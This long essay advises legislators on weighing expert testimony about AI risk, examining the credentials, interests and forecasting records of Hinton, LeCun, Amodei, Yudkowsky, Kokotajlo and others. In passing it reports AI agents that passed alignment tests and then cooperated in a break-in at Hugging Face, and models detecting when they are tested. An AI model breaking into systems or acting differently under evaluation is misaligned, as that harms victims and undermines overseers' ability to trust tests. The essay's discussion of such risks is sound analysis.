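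If the danger from AI is a question of this kind, almost everyone who discusses it is trespassing, including the economists and philosophers who want Hinton to keep to his subject. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to assign intellectual territory and complains that Ballantyne neglects the good outsiders may do. Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers with relevant skills and evidence have a defence more often than most philosophers allow, but that to be justified they must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer.

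A legislator can check that last condition by asking whether speakers who leave their own subject say whose work they are relying on and mention that those people disagree. Failing this test is a reason to discount a speaker's claim, but not to believe the opposite. For example, if Hinton turned out to have no special insight into how soon AI will surpass people, a senator who had come to think it more likely to happen soon because of him should return to their original estimate, which may already have been worrying.

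### The authority of the pioneers

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun deserve attention for more than their prizes, because they were right about AI when most of their colleagues were wrong. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls that most people in AI in 1983 assumed humans would have to deliberately build word meanings into a machine. Today's language models start with nothing like a dictionary and learn meanings from huge amounts of text. Researchers who bet on learning at that time disagreed with most of their field.

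*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay published after Hinton's first warnings, considers how much weight the views of deep learning pioneers should carry. A friend of its author dismissed worries about AI until Hinton voiced them, then sharply changed his mind. In the pioneers' favour, the essay notes that each had spent 30 to 40 years in the field and that they kept working on neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s despite little progress.

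It also gives three reasons for caution. First, the pioneers took up neural networks largely because they resemble the brain, but the networks probably work so well because they form rich mathematical representations. Second, the pioneers were no longer at the frontier. By the essay's count, only one big paper in the previous five years had any of their names on it, and the researchers building the latest models knew more about the details. Third, like nearly everyone else, the pioneers failed to foresee how fast AI would improve in the years just before. The essay concludes that their opinions should count for more than most, but that no individual's opinion on this subject should count for very much. It argues that the friend moved too far.

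The point about the brain is the weakest of the three. A commenter on the essay replied that the pioneers wanted to imitate the brain because it is so capable, and they did build very capable machines, so a partly mistaken reason can still lead to useful research. The failure to foresee the recent pace of progress is more damaging, because Hinton's warnings are partly about that pace, but it counts equally against people who are confident that progress will be slow.

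The pioneers' early bet on neural networks also doesn't prove that they have good judgement. Many researchers spend their careers on unpopular ideas, and people call them pioneers only if the idea works, so some of those who were right will have been lucky. The bet was about what neural networks could learn to do, so it supports the pioneers' judgement about capabilities much more than their judgement about control or politics. Hinton and LeCun both made the bet and both won the Turing Award, so neither fact helps a legislator choose between them.

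Commenters on another online post, *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, suggest a more modest use of his authority. One writes that Hinton's concern is evidence that worrying about extinction "isn't silly", more than evidence that it is correct. That seems about right for someone who knows nothing else about the subject. His concern is enough to put AI risk on a committee's agenda and to refute the claim that only people ignorant of the technology take it seriously.

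### Cowen's objection

In *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) thinks that even the best AI scientists are the wrong people to ask about AI's wider effects. He compares them to public-health officials during the COVID-19 pandemic, who he thinks had too much say over decisions that also involved schools and the economy. He accepts Hinton's expertise and good intentions, but asks who is an expert in modelling how different AI systems will interact and check one another, as human institutions do. That would take an advanced understanding of both computer science and social and political science, and he doubts that anyone has both.

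Cowen also wants a proper comparison of harms and benefits, including the diseases AI might cure, other disasters it might prevent, and the risks of pausing while other countries continue. He came to trust Hinton's judgement less because Hinton, in his remarks about unemployment, ignored the long history of machines freeing people for other work.

This is a good objection to taking policy from Hinton, but a poor argument for Cowen's own optimism. He says his view rests on prior beliefs, such as that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intellectuals talk themselves into doom too easily, and he admits that the question of who is expert in choosing between such beliefs "isn't quite answerable". If nobody knows how AI systems will behave in large numbers, Cowen can't know that they will restrain one another. The break-in at Hugging Face has since provided a little evidence on this,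 because the agents cooperated. But they all came from one company, so the incident doesn't show how rival companies' systems would behave together, which is closer to what Cowen had in mind.

His objection also depends on the claim at issue. A legislator who wants to know whether AI will raise or lower wages should probably ask an economist before Hinton, but an economist has little to add on whether a trained system is likely to deceive the people testing it.

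### LeCun and the company insiders

LeCun became known for neural networks that read handwriting and later worked on computer vision for robots. He has argued that today's language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build safe goals into the systems that eventually do. The first claim is about pace, a subject on which he has relevant knowledge but no better credentials than Hinton. The essay on the pioneers gives the same reason for caution about him as about the others. It advises low confidence in I-JEPA, his alternative design, because the older generation had not made a major discovery at the frontier for some time.

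Yet a person who reassures may need to know about fewer subjects than a person who warns. In an invented example, a catastrophe requires that AI surpass people within 20 years, that its makers then fail to control it, and that society then fail to contain the damage. A legislator gives each step a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened, so the chance of catastrophe is 12.5%. If LeCun convinces the legislator that AI has only a 10% chance of surpassing people in that time, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2.5%, and LeCun needs no expertise in control or politics to make that case. If Hinton instead convinces the legislator that failure of control is 90% likely, the chance of catastrophe rises only to 22.5%.

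So LeCun could go less far outside his expertise than Hinton and still move the estimate more. But he would have to be right about the step he relies on for the whole period. An expert may know that present methods have a flaw without knowing that nobody will fix it in the next 20 years. If he relies instead on engineers building in safe goals, he is making a claim about control, and he should be able to explain how they would do it and how to test whether it worked.

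People inside the companies have different strengths, since they can see systems before the public does and know how much of their work AI already does. Amodei, who has better access to the evidence than Hinton or LeCun, called the "exponential" growth of AI a warning sign in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. But he also told the network that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, so his access hasn't made him a reliable forecaster.

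Each step in Amodei's plan for slowing down is further from what he knows best. He would put outside evaluators inside Anthropic, which he is well qualified to arrange. He also wants leading companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to how fast capabilities advance, which would require exemptions from antitrust law. Finally, he wants coordination with authoritarian governments, where a diplomat's opinion should count for more than his. Coxon learned how companies train models by working on pretraining, and his job let him hear what colleagues feared, but neither would help him much in judging which bill to pass.

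An insider's knowledge also goes out of date after they leave, as Kokotajlo and Hinton both have. It may become less valuable even for those who stay. Kokotajlo expects that if AI takes over the research, the people in charge will depend on AI-written explanations to understand what is happening in their own companies.

### When an expert changes sides

Hinton's warning impressed many people because he had not always been worried. Bennington (2020) argues in a philosophy dissertation, *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, that an expert's change of mind can carry more weight than the same opinion from someone who has always held it. The change adds nothing by itself, but it adds weight when it seems to rest on evidence and the expert shows no sign of cognitive bias. In such cases a novice should sometimes follow the expert even against the current consensus.

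Bennington's favourable example is Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted climate change and came to accept that the world is warming and humans are the main cause. A more doubtful example is the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who has suggested that a piece of an alien craft may be in our solar system. Loeb risks his reputation by saying so, which could mean that he has good evidence or that he enjoys the attention.

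A warning about AI can be stronger evidence when it comes from a former sceptic than from a lifelong pessimist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the warning would raise a legislator's credence in the danger from 5% to about 7%. A sceptic is much less likely to start warning about AI, perhaps with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. That ratio is 6, which would raise the same credence to 24%. This calculation assumes that the legislator picked the sceptic in advance. Among a thousand sceptics, 50 would convert even if there were no danger, and campaigners could put all 50 in front of a committee. A legislator should therefore ask how many experts have moved in the other direction.

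Hinton gave two reasons for changing his mind in 2023, according to KUNC (2023). A chatbot he was testing at Google appeared to understand a joke he told it. He also realised that AI able to outperform people was much closer than he had thought, perhaps five years away rather than the 30 to 50 he had long assumed. The joke is weak evidence, because single vivid experiences tend to make people overreact and understanding a joke is far from being able to take over.

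Hinton had a better reason, which gets less attention. He had spent years looking for ways the brain might learn, and was working on one when he concluded that backpropagation would beat any method modelled on the brain. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works backwards from the network's errors to adjust each of its connections. He also argued that identical copies of a digital system can study different material at the same time and pool what they have learned, which brains cannot do. This evidence came from his own field and went against a belief that had guided his research for decades. By Bennington's standard, it makes a good case for taking his conversion seriously.

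Hinton changed his mind mainly about how capable digital systems could become, and how soon. That should influence a legislator's view of those claims. It is weaker evidence that people can't control such systems, since a system with a better learning method might in principle learn what its makers want, and it is no evidence of how long Congress has to act.

Paul Christiano's more recent change of mind bears more directly on control. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Safety is his speciality, so he changed his mind about the question he knows best. To apply Bennington's test, a legislator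 would still need to ask him what evidence changed his mind, and whether he would have found it as convincing in a calmer week. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If Hinton said he had found a way to control superintelligence and was no longer afraid, that would be far better evidence of safety than LeCun repeating that there was never much to fear.

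## What the person stands to gain or lose

Someone who knows a subject well can still describe it in a way that suits them. Goldman illustrates this with a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that looked at research on new cancer drugs. Research funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for research funded by drug companies.

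Companies may fund the more promising drugs or leave disappointing results unpublished, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. But suppose both groups studied equally good drugs, the non-profit research was always right, and companies never criticised a good drug. Then 38 drugs in every 100 were disappointing, and company-funded research criticised only 5 of those 38. A disappointing drug would escape criticism with probability 33/38, or 0.87, and a good drug with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is only 1.15, so a reader who gave a drug a 62% chance of being good should move to about 65% on learning that company-funded research hadn't criticised it. If company-funded research did criticise the drug, the reader could conclude that it was disappointing.

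People will usually make a statement about AI that serves their interests whether or not it is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. They will usually make a statement against their interests only if they believe it, so it is stronger evidence. Even a sincere speaker with something at stake may be less accurate than a disinterested one. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly, and whose next job depends on sounding convincing in this one.

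### What a resignation proves

Coxon's resignation cost him money. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic employees must stay six months before they can keep their shares, and that Coxon left after four. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, points out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. But if Coxon's post was a stunt for Anthropic's benefit, it is strange that he gave up his shares two months before he could have kept them.

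His interests are mixed. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could lose value under a strict law or gain value if talk of immensely powerful AI excites investors. He also gained a huge audience, which may matter more than shares to someone who wants influence. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone who only wanted to damage a former employer would have left out. He said he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

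When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares he had already earned. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but his refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he said, because he was willing to lose them when he refused.

Hubinger, who stayed in his job, publicly conceded that the company has no plan yet. That would normally be risky for an employee, but within days Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Candour is probably less risky at a company like that than at one whose chief executive dismisses the danger.

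All this evidence concerns sincerity, which is of limited use to a legislator. In an invented example, a speaker is equally likely to be a sincere researcher or a promoter. The researcher would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not, a ratio of 3. The promoter would warn with probability 0.9 in either case. A legislator who can't tell them apart has to average their probabilities, giving 0.75 if the danger is real and 0.55 if it is not, a ratio of about 1.4. If the speaker then gives up a fortune, which no promoter would do, the ratio rises to 3, and the warning raises a 5% credence in the danger to about 14% instead of 7%.

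Giving up a second fortune would not raise the ratio above 3, because that is how well sincere researchers can distinguish a real danger from an imagined one. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he is frightened, but a legislator needs other evidence to decide whether his fear is justified.

### When a company asks for regulation

Amodei's case is harder, because a law that restricts his company might also help it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block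 training or releases. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is bending regulation to its own benefit, in this case by keeping out competitors. Sacks argues that the plan imposes fixed costs, which a large company can absorb but a start-up can't. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but half the revenue of one with $40 million.

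That argument about audits and paperwork is sound, and it also suggests a way to test Anthropic's motives. In October Sacks objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. It would classify any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as frontier AI, a threshold he expected many start-ups to cross eventually. But he conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Congress could raise the threshold and see whether Anthropic still supports the bill. If it does, the charge of capture becomes much less plausible. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

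Anthropic could also benefit from the slower pace itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company has to slow down equally, Anthropic stays ahead. But if only the most capable models have to wait, rivals can use that time to catch up, and Anthropic loses ground under its own proposal. A legislator who wants to know whom the plan favours should check which models have to wait before considering Amodei's character.

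Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. That claim is easy to make. The company's recent decision to delay training its next model by six weeks is better evidence, though an outsider can't easily tell how much revenue the delay cost. His earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, so he knew how the proposal would look.

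He was not alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September, even if it meant less growth. Agreement among fierce rivals carries some weight, but all four might gain from rules that burden newcomers. A company also risks little by endorsing a slowdown that starts only once everyone else has joined. Speaking out may still have been politically damaging, since *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a serious liability in Washington.

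The charge of regulatory capture is mostly about the remedy. Amodei could be right about the danger and still propose a law that suits Anthropic. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A legislator can likewise treat Amodei's alarm as modest evidence of danger and ask somebody else to draft the bill.

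### Who gains from calm, and who from alarm

Sacks has interests too. He made his career as a technology investor, and investors like him own stakes in the kind of start-up he wants to protect. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down by themselves, and said that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). An investor in start-ups might well say this whether the danger was large or small, so his calm is weak evidence of safety. But the strength of his argument about fixed costs doesn't depend on who makes it, because a committee can ask an accountant to estimate those costs.

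The same discount applies to any chief executive who calls the danger exaggerated while selling chips or models that a strict law would make harder to sell. LeCun spent years at Meta, which had invested heavily in AI, and has since founded a company to build an alternative to language models. His claim that language models won't reach human-level intelligence now helps his company attract investors. In his defence, he held the view first and founded the company because of it.

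People who warn about AI can also say that their fear came before their paid work on its dangers. Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 with the aim of speeding AI up, and turned to the dangers only after he became worried about them. Kokotajlo was already afraid when he started his non-profit. Their salaries don't explain why they became afraid, but a salary or a reputation can make a belief harder to give up. If Yudkowsky decided that the danger was small, he would have to disown about two decades of work.

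Goldman worries more about bias that runs through a whole field, because a novice has trouble seeing it. Researchers competing for money may habitually overstate the evidence for their findings, especially to outsiders, or apply lax standards to their own results. AI safety groups could do this with evidence of danger, since many of their donors give because they fear a catastrophe. Researchers who build AI could do it with evidence of safety, since public fear might cost them funding. The most informative witnesses would be a safety researcher who has concluded the risk is small and an investor in AI who has concluded it is large.

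### Guerrero on experts with interests of their own

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to such conflicts. Their standard example of testimony is a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to mislead anyone. Guerrero is interested in what he calls "strategic expertise contexts", where an expert knows far more than the listener, both know it, and their interests differ enough to give some reason for doubt. Examples include a doctor explaining why an operation went badly and a scientist asking for a grant.

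He argues that in these contexts listeners aren't entitled to believe an expert by default and need to investigate first. Even an expert who knows the truth and tells it may fail to pass on knowledge, because a listener who would have believed a self-serving falsehood just as readily was only lucky to hear the truth.

The usual remedy is to make experts disclose their interests. Guerrero thinks disclosure is probably necessary but far from enough, because almost everyone has something to disclose once the list includes fame, power and the wish to be believed. When every expert has an interest, disclosure doesn't tell the listener whom to trust. A senator who has heard from Amodei, Sacks, LeCun and Kokotajlo is in roughly this position.

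He suggests changing the circumstances in which experts speak, for example by making them share the consequences of being wrong. He cites a story about Chinese airline officials who were responsible for protecting their computers from the year 2000 bug, and who were in the air at midnight when the new year began. Product liability, which Sacks favours, works on the same principle because the company pays for the harm. It suits an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where someone can identify the victim and add up the damage, but it works much less well for a catastrophe, which could cause more damage than the company could pay for or leave nobody to sue. AI executives already share the risk of a catastrophe, in a sense, because they would die with everyone else. But an executive who expects a rival to go ahead anyway has little reason to hold back.

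Guerrero admits that this method needs an outcome that non-experts can observe, and that badly chosen rewards backfire, as when executives commit fraud to raise a share price tied to their pay. He also proposes a public Database of Experts, which would record credentials, past successes and lapses of honesty, and let people contest the entries. A neutral body would have to run it and find funding that didn't corrupt it. Legislatures, courts and journalists could then draw experts from the database at random, perhaps a hundred at a time, to see how expert opinion divides.

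### How witnesses reach the policymaker

Random selection would help even if every witness were honest, because someone has usually chosen whom a policymaker hears. Sanders picked three speakers for his briefing, all worried about AI, and an industry lobbyist could as easily have found three who weren't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of AI researchers would be alarmed if the danger were real and 5% if it were not. If a committee picks a researcher at random and that researcher is alarmed, the likelihood ratio is 4. Now suppose that a campaigner looks through 100 researchers for an alarmed one. If their opinions are independent, the campaigner is almost certain to find one if the danger is real, and has a 99.4% chance if it is not. The ratio falls to about 1.006. The witness may say the same words in both cases, and a senator who doesn't know that a campaigner chose the witness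 will give them far too much weight.

Nobody needs to plan this. Coxon's thread drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, by paddo's count. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, while Coxon was a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, so seniority doesn't explain the difference. The summer's incidents probably explain some of it, but people also share the most frightening version of a message, and news outlets don't report on a researcher who thinks the risk is about 1% and goes back to work.

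How an expert came to a committee's attention matters less when other people can confirm what the expert says. Coxon told Mills that AI models detect when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. A committee can ask researchers at other companies whether they see the same thing.

### Questions for a witness

An official can ask most of these questions without any technical knowledge, and can check several of the answers against documents:

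- What would you, your employer and your funders gain or lose if we believed you? Please include shares in companies you have left.
- What did you expect this testimony to cost you when you decided to give it?
- If you had reached the opposite conclusion, could you have said so and kept your job or your grant?
- Which part of your testimony would your employer or your allies prefer you to leave out?
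- Would you still support this bill if it exempted your smaller competitors?
- What is the best evidence against your view, and have you published the results that didn't support it?
- Which of your claims have other experts refuted in public, and how did you respond?
- Has anyone paid you for an opinion on this subject, and have you ever given a different one?

The official should also ask the staff or campaigners who proposed the witness how many other people they considered and what those people thought.

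## How the person's past forecasts have fared

Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. Motives matter less here, because a forecast that came true is a success whatever the forecaster stood to gain by making it. But the forecaster must have stated it clearly and early enough for others to check. A forecast such as "AI will read scans better than radiologists by 2021" can be proved wrong, but no outcome could disprove "AI could transform medicine."

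### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a bold forecaster gives an event a 95% chance, a cautious one gives it 60%, and it doesn't happen. The bold forecaster gave that outcome a 5% chance and the cautious one gave it 40%, so the result favours the cautious forecaster by 8 to 1. If the event had happened, it would have favoured the bold forecaster by only about 1.6 to 1.

These ratios multiply over a series of separate questions. Suppose the bold forecaster gives 95% to each of ten events, the cautious one gives 70%, and seven of the ten happen. The bold forecaster gains a little on each of the seven but loses far more on the other three, so the overall ratio is about 25 to 1 in favour of the cautious forecaster. The cautious forecaster is also perfectly calibrated on these ten events, meaning that the stated probability matches the share that happened.

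Good calibration alone doesn't show that someone can predict events. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't predict how any toss will land. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, also gives credit for confidence when the forecast is right. Huang, in *Track Records*, uses a version in which 1 is a perfect score. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and subtracts the result from 1. For an event that didn't happen, a forecast of 95% scores about 0.10 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.64.

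### How little a good record may prove

If 100 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three of them will get all five right. An audience that hears only from those three will think they are gifted. Many people have made public predictions about AI, so a few would have impressive short records even if everyone were guessing. A legislator who hears that a witness made a correct prediction should ask how many other predictions the witness made, and whether anyone was paying attention to the witness before that one came true.

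A track record also depends on how hard the questions were. Huang points out that a top scientist may take on only very hard problems and so have a worse record than a mediocre colleague. Experts may also prefer to publish their controversial beliefs, because nobody is interested in the safe ones.

Huang's main finding is that deferring to people with good records can do harm even when everyone can see those records in full. In a computer simulation, scientists estimate a coin's bias from their own tosses and from the opinions of colleagues with the best records. The group ended up less accurate than one in which everyone relied on their own tosses, and worse at recognising its best members, because it settled too soon on the opinions of a few. This suggests caution about a field in which many people follow the same successful forecaster. It doesn't give a senator reason to ignore records,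 because the simulation is about experts listening to one another.

### Garfinkel's case against special deference to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, responded by going through his old predictions. Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, took the danger seriously himself. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high. But he thought people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. He had four main examples:

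- **Nanotechnology.** In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive no later than 2010, and expected them to lead to human extinction by default.
- **His own AI.** In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed people at some time between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- **Sudden, local progress.** In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small team in a basement that has a few deep insights and writes an AI able to reprogram itself. It would need little computing power. On Garfinkel's reading, economic output might then jump by more than a dozen orders of magnitude, which is over a trillionfold.
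- **Early arguments for AI risk.** By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thought the arguments still had important gaps, particularly their reliance on AI improving very suddenly, and that Yudkowsky wrote as if they were close to decisive.

Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He still thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes.

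Garfinkel later also conceded that he had never explained how he found his examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he had read old papers and mailing lists for another purpose. He also thought he had given too little support for his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve, because he listed the mistakes without properly weighing them against Yudkowsky's unusually long study of the subject. And he would have qualified or dropped his example about "coherence arguments", which are attempts to predict how advanced AI will behave from the mathematics of rational choice, because commenters had persuaded him that there was a more charitable reading of what Yudkowsky meant.

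A list like this can show that someone is capable of large, confident mistakes, but not how often they make them. Four bad forecasts would be damning out of eight but not out of 200, and Garfinkel didn't count the rest. Still, Yudkowsky probably thought hard about the nanotechnology forecast, as people usually do when they stake years of work on a prediction. Garfinkel understood it to be a substantial part of the reason for founding Yudkowsky's institute, which set out to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology could destroy the world.

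### Youth and early insight

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was barely 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. One defender compared Garfinkel's criticism to digging up somebody's high-school essays.

Garfinkel didn't accept the comparison. Few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then help found an organisation to prevent it. The old forecast also closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one. A disavowed forecast still counts, though learning from it is a reason to expect better next time. Garfinkel could find no sign that Yudkowsky had done so. A commenter pointed him to a dialogue in which Yudkowsky makes fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected a nanotechnology war before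 2015. Yudkowsky admits the error in that passage and adds that hardly anyone attached probabilities to forecasts in those days, but he doesn't explain there why he should be nearly certain of doom now. Youth also doesn't excuse what he said to Hanson in 2008, when he was nearly 30.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a better defence of Yudkowsky, who was among the first to see that AI might be dangerous. Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Many people have no embarrassing predictions only because they never made a large claim. If the public judges everyone by their embarrassing predictions, it will reward people who keep quiet or repeat what others think, and original thinkers will lose influence.

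Garfinkel answered that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. For example, whoever first took seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory may not be the most reliable guide to it today. Pioneers grow attached to their theories, and some are early only because they are quick to be confident. Garfinkel would still defer to pioneers somewhat more than to others, all else equal, but thinks a poor record can cancel that out.

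### Trusting ideas and trusting probabilities

Ngo and Garfinkel agree that Yudkowsky is overconfident but disagree about how to respond. Garfinkel would give his views less weight. Ngo would correct his estimates, for example by treating a stated 90% as 45%, but still give the corrected view a lot of weight. He argues that few people have a coherent picture of where AI is going, and that someone who takes each probability from a different expert will lose the connections between those probabilities.

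In his reply, Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker but doubts that his probability estimates deserve unusual weight. Ngo thinks innovation matters most, because deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously. He argues that few decisions depend on whether an estimate is too high by a factor of two.

Another participant, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, objected that this is a researcher's way of looking at it. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at something like 99.99%. If that were right, preventing an extinction-level pandemic would matter in only one future out of 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. If the chance were 50%, prevention would matter in half of them. A funder would therefore value pandemic work 5,000 times more at 50% than at 99.99%.

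For legislators, Shah is mostly right. A researcher choosing a topic can use a good idea without knowing how probable it is. But a senator deciding between a testing requirement and a permanent ban on superintelligence, like the one Sanders proposed, needs to know whether the danger is nearer 1% or 99%. Committee staff could reasonably use Yudkowsky's writing to decide which failures to ask AI companies about, but they would be unwise to adopt his near-certainty, since confident probability estimates are the weakest part of his record.

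### The disputed predictions at the end of 2026

The forecasts about nanotechnology and his own team's AI were wrong. The prediction that powerful AI would need little computing power has also failed so far. Companies have made much of their progress by training models on more data with more chips, and by using more computation for each answer.

AI has also had large effects without any sudden takeover. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the scenario Yudkowsky gave Hanson, AI would hardly have mattered until a single project leapt ahead of the rest of the world.

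Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden leap in AI is still open. He expected the leap to begin once AI could improve itself, and companies are only starting to train AI to do the whole research process. If automated research produces an explosion of progress in the next few years, he will have been largely right about the speed but wrong that it would come from a small team in a basement. Hanson hasn't clearly won the debate either. He was closer on the importance of computing power and data, but he praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel himself thought Yudkowsky was the more reasonable of the two on some other points.

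Nobody can test the early arguments for extinction by waiting for the outcome, since no one would survive to confirm them. The break-in at Hugging Face, by agents that had done reasonably well on alignment tests, supports Yudkowsky's general worry that training may not produce the goals developers intend. But it doesn't support a probability of extinction near 100%, because someone who put the chance at 5% would also have expected incidents of this kind.

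### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Ten years have now passed, and radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. The Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

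Hinton admitted the mistake in May 2025. He said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His distinction between image analysis and the whole job is fair, since jobs and salaries depend on much more than who reads a scan best. But almost any failed forecast can be right about the direction, and his warning to Congress is largely about timing. If "completely obvious" meant 95%, he gave the actual outcome a 5% chance, one-eighth of the 40% given by anyone who said 60%. A health service that had taken his advice would now be short of specialists who take many years to train.

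His correct forecasts have mostly been about how neural networks learn. In a 2018 lecture reported by Fortune, he said that language systems work much better without any built-in linguistic knowledge, and this has proved true of today's language models.

Hinton's date for AI replacing radiologists was too early, but he later decided that his pre-2023 dates for superhuman AI were too late. His errors run in both directions, so a legislator can't correct his "maybe a year" by adding a few years. His record supports trusting him about what neural networks can learn, but gives little reason to trust his dates.

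### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Kokotajlo has the most impressive record of the seven people in this debate, at least on the pace of AI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that described each year from 2022 to 2026. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He foresaw that companies would lose interest in simply making models bigger and would have them work for longer, in groups of AI agents that call on one another and check one another's work. He also foresaw the arrival of useful AI assistants in 2026 and the American fight with China over chips, though he expected the chip fight two years later than it happened.

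Several of his forecasts were wrong. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, and an internet so divided that conservatives and liberals would use separate technology. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024. He also thought companies would train their AI agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were right, but only seven of the 16 for 2024, a decline one would expect when each year of a story builds on the one before. Claims about technology did better than claims about society. One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and some of the predictions were as vague as "the hype is building".

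This record is less likely to be luck than five correct coin tosses would be, but the 35 predictions come from one story and are not independent tests. Many of them would come true together if language models kept improving, which was the story's central prediction. Other people also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo's story is famous partly because it turned out well. Some of the praise comes from interested parties. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right" before listing exceptions, and its author, Scott Alexander, helped write the later scenario that it introduces.

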